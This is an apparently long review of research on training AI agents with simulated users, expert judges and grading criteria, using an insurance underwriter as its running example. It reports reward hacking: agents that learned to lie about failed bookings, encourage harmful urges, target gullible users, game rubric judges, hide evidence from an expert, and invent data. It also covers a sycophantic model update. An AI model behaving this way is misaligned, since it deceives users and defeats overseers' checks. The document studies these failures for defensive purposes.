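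Suh and colleagues repeated the training with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and found the same ranking. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had a win rate of 67.0 per cent against the untrained assistant, compared with 54.9 per cent for the one trained with the basic role-playing simulator.

The advantage over the basic role-playing simulator was largest in creative writing (12.9 percentage points of checklist items) and also large in editing (10.2). In mathematics and programming, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest those tasks depend more on solving the problem than on responding to the user. By the same reasoning, a better simulated underwriter might help an agent explain a price better without making the price more accurate.

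Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulators. With fine-tuned simulators, the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one was 67.9 per cent at 7 billion parameters, 68.4 at 14 billion and 75.0 at 32 billion. With the most elaborate role-playing simulators, it was 61.3 per cent for the original 14-billion-parameter model, 60.0 for a newer model of the same size and 63.3 for a newer 32-billion-parameter model. The differences among the role-playing simulators are too small to distinguish from chance.

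A larger model may write more fluently without behaving more like a customer, whereas fine-tuning gives a model human behaviour to imitate. None of these role-playing simulators was a leading model, but the *MIMESIS* experiment included one, GPT-5.5. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 also did worse than the agent trained with a much smaller simulator built to imitate people.

However, a cheaper method that doesn't simulate a user did about as well on WildBench. Suh and colleagues took real conversations, had the assistant write one reply at various points, and rewarded each reply separately. The resulting assistant won 49.3 per cent of comparisons with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench also tests single replies, so it suits this method and can't measure whether an assistant's question helps two turns later.

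A developer with many records of real underwriters' comments could therefore use them directly before building a simulator. But while the records can show that an underwriter asked for sources after reading one draft, they can't show how she would have responded to the new agent's draft. To practise for output-driven change, an agent needs a simulator or a person.

### Testing across simulators

The same experiment shows how much a developer can learn by testing an agent with unfamiliar simulators. Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator. They also paired each assistant with a second fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on different WildChat conversations and was not used to train the assistants. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

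| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-playing | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
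| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the basic role-playing simulator would have seen almost no difference between the assistant trained with it, which scored 88.5, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which scored 88.7. When tested with a second fine-tuned simulator, which neither assistant had encountered, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. People in the writing study also preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

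With the fine-tuned simulator as the test user, the assistant trained with real openings also fell further behind as conversations got longer, but the gap stayed about the same when the test user was the simulator it was trained with. Developers should therefore test whole conversations, especially if an expert's standard may change late in the work.

But testing across simulators greatly overstated the benefit of training with the basic role-playing simulator. That training raised the score by 20 points with the simulator itself and by 12 points with either fine-tuned simulator, but people noticed no clear improvement. A developer would reasonably have expected people to notice a 12-point gain measured with an unfamiliar and fairly realistic simulator.

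The judges may be part of the explanation. Suh and colleagues changed the simulated user in these tests, but the scores came from the same two judge models that had supplied the reward in training. If an assistant has learned to write replies that those judges score highly, it keeps that advantage with every simulator. On WildBench, which used different judges, the improvement was small (a 55.4 per cent win rate) and much closer to what people reported.

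A developer should change both the simulated expert and the judge when testing an agent. If the agent does poorly with several unfamiliar simulators, that is a good reason to reject it, but doing well only justifies the cost of testing it with people. *MIMESIS* passed this kind of test with nine simulators. Most of its gyms score agents by fixed rules, so using the same judge in training and testing is less of a concern. Its simulators may still share habits that people don't have, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

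There is also little evidence that such tests can predict people's preferences. In Suh and colleagues' study, people compared only three assistants, and simulators predicted a clear winner in all three comparisons but were right in only two. A stronger check would be to rank ten or more agents with a set of simulators and see whether people rank them in the same order.

### From chat to expert work

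Suh and colleagues' result makes it plausible that a fine-tuned simulated underwriter would also train a better agent than a role-playing one. But their assistants were very small by current standards, and a stronger model might gain less because it already handles difficult users well. The conversations were ordinary chat in English, and the participants judged drafts they had no need to use. The users' standards may have changed as they read, but nobody measured this or changed the standards on purpose.

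A fine-tuned underwriter would also be harder to build. Hundreds of thousands of people's conversations with chatbots are available, but an insurer may have only a few thousand recorded reviews. Suh and colleagues note that their simulator learned from a short description of a goal and the conversation so far, so it would struggle to follow the long instructions of a test such as τ-bench. A simulated underwriter would also have to follow claims files and company rules. In the warehouse environment, only the model that phrases the underwriter's comments would need fine-tuning, which might be easier.

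The simulator can also become less realistic during training, as the assistant's conversations stop resembling the ones the simulator learned from. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from different points in real conversations and simulating only the next few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. Such short simulations have a drawback when the expert's standard changes, because a simulation that ends after two turns can't show that an early question would have prevented a rejection at turn 5.

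### An experiment with standards that change

To find out whether practice with changing standards helps, a researcher could combine Suh and colleagues' design with real underwriters. Copies of one agent would train with the same simulated underwriter, the same judge and the same number of episodes, under three different conditions:

- Her standard stays fixed within each episode.
- Her standard changes partway through some episodes, sometimes with an announcement and sometimes without one.
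- She has the same variety of standards as in the changing condition, but states each one at the start and keeps it.

In the third condition, an agent practises with the same variety of requirements, but the standards don't change. Without this condition, an agent trained with changing standards might do better just because it had practised with more kinds of requirement. If it also beats the agent from the third condition, the changes themselves must have helped.

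Real underwriters would then work with all three agents and an untrained one, without knowing which was which. In half the assignments, the insurer would introduce a new rule after the second draft. Other underwriters would decide whether each final memo met the rules in force. The researcher would also count how many drafts each agent needed, how many old requirements it broke, and how often it changed a memo to meet a demand that nobody had made.

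Assignments without a new rule matter as much as those with one, because an agent that expects change may react to every passing remark. Suppose training with changing standards raises the share of acceptable memos from 60 to 70 per cent when the rules change but lowers it from 80 to 78 per cent when they don't. The training then helps overall only if more than one assignment in six involves a change. At an insurer where only one assignment in twenty involves a change, the agent would produce about 1.4 fewer acceptable memos per hundred.

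This experiment would be expensive but feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent, the researcher would need about 350 memos from each agent on the assignments with a new rule. For two agents, that is 700 memos, or about 23 each for 30 underwriters. The number needed would differ somewhat because memos reviewed by the same person aren't independent. To save the underwriters' time, the researcher could first weed out the weakest agents using tests with unfamiliar simulators and judges.

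An insurer can introduce a rule on schedule, but a researcher can't schedule the changes an underwriter makes to her standard because of what she reads in a draft. To study these output-driven changes, the researcher could ask her after each draft whether she has added or dropped a requirement, and why. Different agents would write different drafts and so prompt different changes. An agent whose first draft shows the flood losses might look worse only because it gave her more reasons to revise her standard. The second group of underwriters should therefore judge the final memos by her full list of requirements and note which ones the insurer would have wanted anyway.

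## Experiments in which agents exploit the simulation

Suh and colleagues' assistant gained 12 to 20 points in simulated conversations after training with a basic role-playing simulator, but people noticed no clear improvement. Training can produce this result whenever the simulated expert misjudges some replies, because the agent gets as much reward from a mistake in its favour as from a better memo. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent's reward rises without the improvement the reward is meant to measure. In the experiments below, no agent worked with a real specialist, and no specialist's standard changed.

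### How training finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts and keeps the one that the simulated underwriter scores highest. The drafts' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, and her scores contain random errors with the same spread. The winning draft will look about 0.18 better than the average draft but will really be only about 0.09 better, because picking the highest score picks out lucky errors as well as good drafts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for errors that are normally distributed and unrelated to quality:

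expected true gain = apparent gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Here X is the true quality and Z is the error. With errors like these, more selection still improves the memos, but by less than it raises the scores.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the work correctly, so a constant error does no harm. The dangerous errors are those that grow with something the agent can do more of. If each compliment in a memo adds 0.03 to the simulated score and takes 0.01 off the real one, training will teach the agent to keep adding compliments even as the memo gets worse.

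Simulated users seem to have an exploitable weakness even before training starts. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic than the people they talked to, and that simulated users were even more sycophantic than the models. An agent could win such a user's approval with poor work.

Agents can also exploit a simulator's predictability. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), one agent trained with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied, and another trained with a more random version of the same user. The first agent's reward rose faster and higher, but it adapted to its simulated user's quirks and got worse at working with other models as users. More variety is therefore a useful defence, but randomness probably can't remove a mistake that the simulator makes however it words its reply. To deal with that kind of mistake, a developer needs simulators that make different ones.

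### The rise and fall of true quality

To measure this damage, researchers need true scores for a huge number of replies, which are expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter language model that scores replies, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models to predict those labels, and then optimised a language model's replies for the proxies' scores.

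They did this either by RL or by generating n replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As the proxy score went up, the gold score rose at first and later fell. It followed these curves:

- best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the replies have moved from those of the original model. The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both numbers depend on the method and the proxy.

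For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true gain from best-of-n selection peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 replies, and falls back to zero at d = 4. With RL, the true gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger agent didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. Penalising the agent for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The developer still has to know when to stop, and the proxy's score can't show that because it keeps rising.

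The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. It also reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline but helps less each time. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors.

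Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 41 per cent. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers selected and reweighted existing replies instead of training an agent, and no people supplied preferences.

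A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a limited guide to how well it works in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than judges that answered directly, but usually produced worse agents. A developer who chose a simulated underwriter only for its agreement with real underwriters could therefore end up with a worse agent.

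### Manipulation learned from simulated users

The work so far scored single replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an agent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users. The agent was a small model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated conversations of one or two exchanges. After each round, the researchers trained the agent towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones. They set up four situations in which users might reward bad conduct.

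| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
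| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour. The researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that training finds such weaknesses but does not measure how many real users have them.

An agent may learn to exploit users even when few of them reward it. In another version of the first situation, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the agent for encouraging their urges. The agent learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

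Such targeting is hard to detect by testing with people. If 2 per cent of underwriters approve any memo that flatters them, a test with 30 randomly chosen underwriters has a 55 per cent chance of including none of them. The developer would need about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harm only a little, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. It also improved the agent's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the agent look safer than it was.

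They also used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the agent from lying about the booking, but the agent learned to discourage the user from travelling instead. A judge separate from the simulated expert removes only the conduct it recognises, so the agent can still learn whatever the judge misses.

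El and Zou (2025) found related effects in newer models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 different personas, and training favoured the message that most of them preferred. Harmful content became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm.

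Some of these increases were large and others were tiny. With one training method, the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, which is about three more among 1,024 products, and disinformation in its posts fell.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's pitches. These people preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9 per cent. The simulation therefore matched people's preferences accurately, but this accuracy doesn't prevent deception. If real underwriters are misled by confident prose, an accurate simulation of them will teach an agent to write it. People who test the agent for a developer need the claims files and enough time to check the memo against them. Otherwise, they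 may approve of the same false claims.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how much models influence real people's beliefs and decisions in Britain, the United States and India. It evaluates models that have already been trained, so it can't show whether training on simulated feedback made them more manipulative.

### Gaming written criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can exploit a judge that checks its work against a list of criteria. The researchers trained the same small agent on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models, whose grades were not used in training, then graded the agent's answers against the same criteria.

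Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three other models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. On HealthBench, the test with physicians' criteria, the agent trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its improvement by the end of training, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving.

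The judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred something the answer didn't state, or when the answer was merely on the right topic. An agent could exploit this in the warehouse memo by listing past claims without their amounts, if the judge still ticked "lists past claims with amounts".

A better judge can't make up for a list of criteria that omits something important. After the agent was trained with the stronger judge, models that graded by the criteria preferred it to the untrained agent, but models that graded without them preferred the untrained one. The trained agent's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. No specialists graded these answers, although the three leading models agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as well as such graders agree with one another.

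In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in a judge to see which ones an agent would find. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contains a chosen feature. A small agent learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It didn't in the other two, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

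On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began after 116 training steps when the bonus was for certain words, after 301 when it was for a particular format, and after 478 when it was for self-praise. The agent tended to find a feature sooner if the feature was already more common in its good answers than in its bad ones. If a judge overvalues the phrase "in line with our guidelines", an agent might therefore start exploiting this early, and the developer might not notice, because good memos use the phrase too.

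Exploitation also reduced the agent's real ability. On HealthBench, the untrained agent scored 42.8. Training without a planted bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

One defence is to test the agent with a different measure from the one that rewarded it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses simulated users' ratings as the reward and WildBench's checklists as the test. Another is to find the gaps in the criteria before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. Using several judges also helps, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging the judges' scores won't stop the agent from writing long memos if every judge likes them.

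### Training the simulator before the agent

A developer can also try to correct the simulated expert instead of adding judges. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang and colleagues fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter simulator on recorded user messages. The simulator has access to the correct answer, so it can detect when the agent is wrong. They then freeze the simulator and use it to train a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, in conversations of up to seven exchanges. The agent gets a reward only at the end of each conversation, for a correct answer in mathematics or for a document that resembles a target text.

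The table gives average results over three test runs, with standard deviations. BLEU measures how much of the target's wording the final document shares.

| How the agent trained | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| Fixed conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Role-playing simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

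Fine-tuning the simulator made a clear difference in editing, where the agent trained with the role-playing simulator did worse than the untrained agent. In mathematics, the difference between the two simulators was within the variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues argue that role-playing simulators accept wrong answers and give away the solution, and that agents learn to exploit both weaknesses. Here the reward depended on the final answer or document, not on the user's approval, so only giving away the solution could have raised it directly. An agent that had learned to extract the target text from its simulated user would do badly with a user who withheld it. That would fit the editing result, but so would other explanations, such as this agent's longer conversations.

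According to the paper's appendix, the "human" messages came from a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, although the paper describes the fine-tuned simulator as aligned with human behaviour. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests and judged the mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that an agent does better when its training simulator resembles its test simulator, but it provides no evidence about people. Suh and colleagues' study used real messages and human judges, so it supports fine-tuning much better.

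Freezing the simulator is also a weakness, because it can't adapt as the agent's conversations change during training. Wang and colleagues suggest training the simulator further alongside the agent, with a second model that tries to distinguish the simulator's messages from human ones.

### What a changing standard adds

Changing the underwriter's weights will expose an agent that has learned only that she likes short memos, but it doesn't help against a flaw in the judge that raises scores under every standard. In the earlier example where her priorities moved in different directions, following them scored only 0.065 more than always writing draft B. If her judge also adds 0.1 for a stock phrase about compliance, the agent gains more from using the phrase than from following her priorities.

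*Rubric Dropout* (2026) is the closest test of changing criteria as a defence. It proposes leaving out a random part of the grading criteria at each training step to reduce reward hacking, and compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. However, the criteria don't change during an episode, and the agent doesn't have to notice that they vary between steps. Nobody seems to have tested whether an expert who changes her standards during an episode makes an agent harder to fool or less likely to cheat.

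An agent may also be able to exploit a changing standard by making it easier to meet. Williams and colleagues partly tested this in simulated conversations with users about trying something harmful. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the agent's later replies more highly, and the agent learned to make users more likely to go ahead. So an agent can learn to change the person whose ratings it depends on. But the simulated people were ordinary users, their mood changed rather than a professional standard, and the researchers call their set-up unrealistic.

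An agent can also score higher by preventing a change in the expert's standards that ought to happen. Suppose the agent hasn't learned to find sources, which the underwriter demands under the rule triggered by a large flood loss. If the agent shows the loss in draft A, it scores 0.55 under her new weights. If it hides the loss, she keeps her old weights and it scores 0.65, even if the omission lowers the draft's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6.

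The separate reward weights described earlier stop the agent from gaining reward by persuasion, but they don't stop it from hiding the flood loss if the weights depend on what the draft shows. The developer can make them depend on the claims files instead, so that the new weights apply whenever the files contain a large flood loss. Hiding the loss then scores 0.43, and showing it scores 0.55.

This works only when the reason for the change is already in the files. When a simulated expert wants something new because a draft gave her the idea for it, the program has no independent record of what her standard should have become. The developer then has to decide which of her standards counts, and check with real experts whether the agent improved the work or just steered her towards something easier.

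## Human experts and real users in working training programmes

An insurer has to pay real underwriters to check whether an agent's memos have improved. AI developers already buy expert judgement on a large scale, and some also train on their customers' reactions. Most published statistics about this work come from companies that sell it.

### Human and synthetic feedback compared

The first comparisons used video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips a second or two long and asked which showed better behaviour. A program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the agent's reward. In the synthetic version, a computer made these choices using the true score.

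On most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Human answers worked better for teaching a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which it stayed upright. But the synthetic answers were correct by definition, because they came from the task's true score. A simulated underwriter has no such score, so this experiment doesn't show that it could replace a real underwriter.

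People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did, and the researchers kept collecting new judgements as it learned. When they collected all the judgements at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one model to summarise Reddit posts using people's choices between pairs of summaries, and another using a language model's choices. People preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI feedback to those of the model both had started from 71 per cent of the time. For the model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73 per cent. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred neither. However, the task did not require specialist knowledge, and the standards for judging summaries did not change.

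In professional work, models may be weaker at writing criteria than at applying them. Judge models apply physicians' criteria about as consistently as physicians do. But *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that, with the same judge, human-written criteria were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones. Adding more model-written criteria helped less and less, while more human-written ones kept helping.

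*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* also compares training on experts' criteria with earlier training on generated ones, but the base models and training methods differed too, so the result is only suggestive. One proposed reason for the experts' advantage is that they can adjust the difficulty of the tasks. The strongest models passed at most 40.4 per cent of one set of tasks and about 31 per cent of the other. Moderately difficult tasks and partial credit from long lists of criteria both make it less likely that all attempts in a group will earn the same reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using experts' criteria this way for work that has no checkable right answer.

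### The market for expert judgement

Mercor, which began as a recruitment business, supplies experts to AI developers. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, CNN, February 2026) describes the work of one of its physicians, Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model about cases from her own practice, as either a patient or a doctor would, and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write grading criteria and grade the model's answers against them. Developers train the model to get good grades.

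These are real specialists, but they write their standard before the grading. The practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to revise their criteria once they saw the outputs, and physicians may want to as well. Chiao also describes a gut feeling that comes from sitting with patients and goes beyond their history and lab results. A list of criteria will probably miss some of that.

Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write jokes and criteria, but it had trouble with comedy because people disagree about what is funny. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the company needed experts who knew how humour varies from place to place.

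In February, Foody said that Mercor was paying experts more than $1 million a day. By August, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) claims a network of more than five million experts. If both headcounts are right, about 0.6 per cent of the network is paid on a given day. Foody also claims $3 billion in annualised gross revenue from over 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. An analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, valued the whole market at $17 billion or more in February.

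Advertised rates reach $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a physicist and $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working under a false name recalls that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that pay was withheld for work that ran over. This is one person's account, but an underwriter paid this way might pass memos she would otherwise question. Her standard would then look more lenient, although she had only stopped checking the figures.

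### Fictional companies

Foody argues that an agent needs to know both how a job is done and how a particular company wants it done. An outside physician or underwriter can mostly teach how the job is done. To teach a company's preferences, developers simulate whole companies for agents to practise in, on a larger scale than Snorkel AI's insurance environment.

Cirrus Sleep is a pillow maker that exists only in files created by the company Turing. The American radio station WOWO summarises *The Atlantic*'s report on it. The invented employees have salaries and personal lives, often burn out and rarely take time off, and the report raises the question of whether agents could pick up such habits. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants build similar simulations. One concerns a wrongful-death lawsuit and has more than 100 invented documents, including a death certificate.

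*Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes how Turing, where Weichsel works, made Cirrus Sleep. It has more than 1,100 files covering one financial year, and finance and operations practitioners wrote over 500 tasks. Some figures conflict by design. For example, the number of orders in the accounts differs from the number on the sales platform, so the grading criteria specify which source the agent should use.

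Turing has several judge models look for faults in each task. Human experts can then dispute the reported faults, and the company settles each dispute with a ruling instead of averaging the opinions. The judges confidently reported some faults that weren't real because they couldn't process enough of the material. Some of the experts' reference answers also failed the experts' own criteria, so a developer can't assume that either the judges or the experts are always right when they disagree.

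Turing tested six models once each on 40 tasks. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 41.3 out of 100. In one task, a model needed monthly customer figures that didn't exist, so it invented a smooth series that added up to the correct annual total. Because the total was correct, only the criteria about sourcing revealed the invention. An underwriter may start asking for sources after seeing a figure like that.

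The tasks are separate, with fixed criteria, so they don't test whether an agent can follow a manager who changes her mind. Turing plans to extend the company's history to four or five years, with downturns and changes of leadership. A new finance director would count as an external change of standard only if the criteria changed when she arrived.

Real company records might show how standards change. Turing's *AGI Advance* (2026) introduces CompanyBench, a test and training dataset based on five years of a real financial technology company's operations. Another supplier, micro1, plans to spend $1 billion on company data within a year (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). If such records include dated policies and rejected drafts, a developer could see how soon managers began to enforce a new rule. The start-up Plato pays professionals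 to recreate their own jobs as simulations. It claims that checking both an agent's result and how the agent reached it stops the agent from gaming the test (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

### Simulated users at Yandex

Cirrus Sleep gives an agent a company's files, while the Russian technology company Yandex also simulates the person making the request. In Kommersant's *Сыграть человека* ("To Play a Human"), Ivan Ershov, who leads agent development for Yandex's assistant Alice AI, describes an environment with three language models. One is the agent, one plays the user, and a "jury" model judges the whole conversation.

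Ershov says the simulated user takes the most work. Early simulators followed fixed rules and were always logical, consistent and patient, whereas real people forget things, get confused, lose patience and change their request halfway through. He says developers have therefore turned to language models trained on interview transcripts, with added randomness, internal states and different personalities. The simulated users are ordinary customers booking haircuts or restaurant tables rather than specialists.

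Yandex rewards its agent for sparing the user unnecessary decisions and penalises needless questions. But the agent also tended to invent missing details, so the team built a small environment with deliberately incomplete requests and penalised the agent whenever it didn't ask. Because the first penalty discourages questions and the second encourages them, the developer has to set their sizes to suit real users, much like the penalty for a question in the ask-or-guess example.

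As evidence for such simulators, Ershov cites a 2024 Stanford study that reported 85 per cent accuracy. This means that the simulated people matched participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The figure doesn't show how accurately a simulator would imitate someone who changes a booking.

Yijia Shao, a Stanford researcher, says in a talk published by Snorkel AI that simulated users are useful because a person can't sit beside the computers and respond throughout training. Her team often trains agents with simulated users and tests them with real ones, because the agents made similar kinds of error with both. Suh and colleagues' study with 283 people shows why testing with real users still matters.

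### The cost of a million episodes

Suppose an agent trains for a million episodes. In the first design, a real underwriter paid $150 an hour replies five times per episode and spends two minutes on each reply. In the second, a simulated underwriter uses 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per episode, at $2 per million tokens. In the third, the simulation handles every episode and real underwriters review 1 per cent of the episodes, spending ten minutes on each.

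| Who responds | Expert hours | Expert pay | Simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 167,000 | $25,000,000 | – | $25,000,000 |
| Simulation only | 0 | – | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Simulation, with 1% reviewed | 1,670 | $250,000 | $20,000 | $270,000 |

The prices are assumptions, and two minutes per reply is short for a memo with claims files. At ten minutes per reply, the experts would cost $125 million. The table leaves out the cost of building the simulation and running the agent. In Turing's test, the average cost of a run was between $0.95 and $9.09, depending on the model. At those prices, a million runs would cost about $1 million to $9 million, so the simulated underwriter would be one of the cheapest parts of the programme.

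Using a judge model cost even less in *Autorubric* (2026). A small model trained for 50 steps, each with 32 tasks and eight attempts at each task, producing 12,800 answers. Judging them against criteria curated by experts cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer. Human experts spending two minutes on each answer would have cost $64,000. But the average training score rose for three passes through the tasks and then fell, so paying for more judging wouldn't necessarily have produced a better model.

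A large company could afford expert feedback on a million episodes. The cost, $25 million, is about six days of Mercor's reported payments in August. Waiting for the feedback may be a bigger problem, because each training step with 256 episodes would need about 43 hours of underwriters' time before the model could be updated.

Real underwriters also make it harder to compare attempts at the same task. If eight of them each review one attempt, some of the difference in reward comes from how strict each underwriter is. If one underwriter reviews all eight, the first few may change what she expects from the rest. A developer can avoid both problems with a simulated underwriter by resetting it before every attempt.

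### Training on customers' reactions

A company with many customers can get human reactions without paying for them. Cursor makes a code editor whose model suggests a programmer's next edit. According to its post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the model earned 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepted and −0.25 for one that the user rejected. It earned 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

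0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if the estimated chance that users will accept it is above 25 per cent. Cursor reports that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next step.

Many of these users are professionals, and if they began to reject a style of code, the model could learn this within hours. But a rejection doesn't show whether the programmer's standard has changed or the suggestion didn't suit the file. Users also accept code before anyone knows whether it will cause trouble later.

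Real users' approval can be a misleading training signal, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model more likely to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

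The model did well on automatic tests before the release, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no test for flattery that could block a release, went ahead. Several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from the ratings.

An insurer could reduce this risk by comparing the approved memos with later claims, but there may not be a flood for years. Until then, the insurer has to rely on checks against the claims files.

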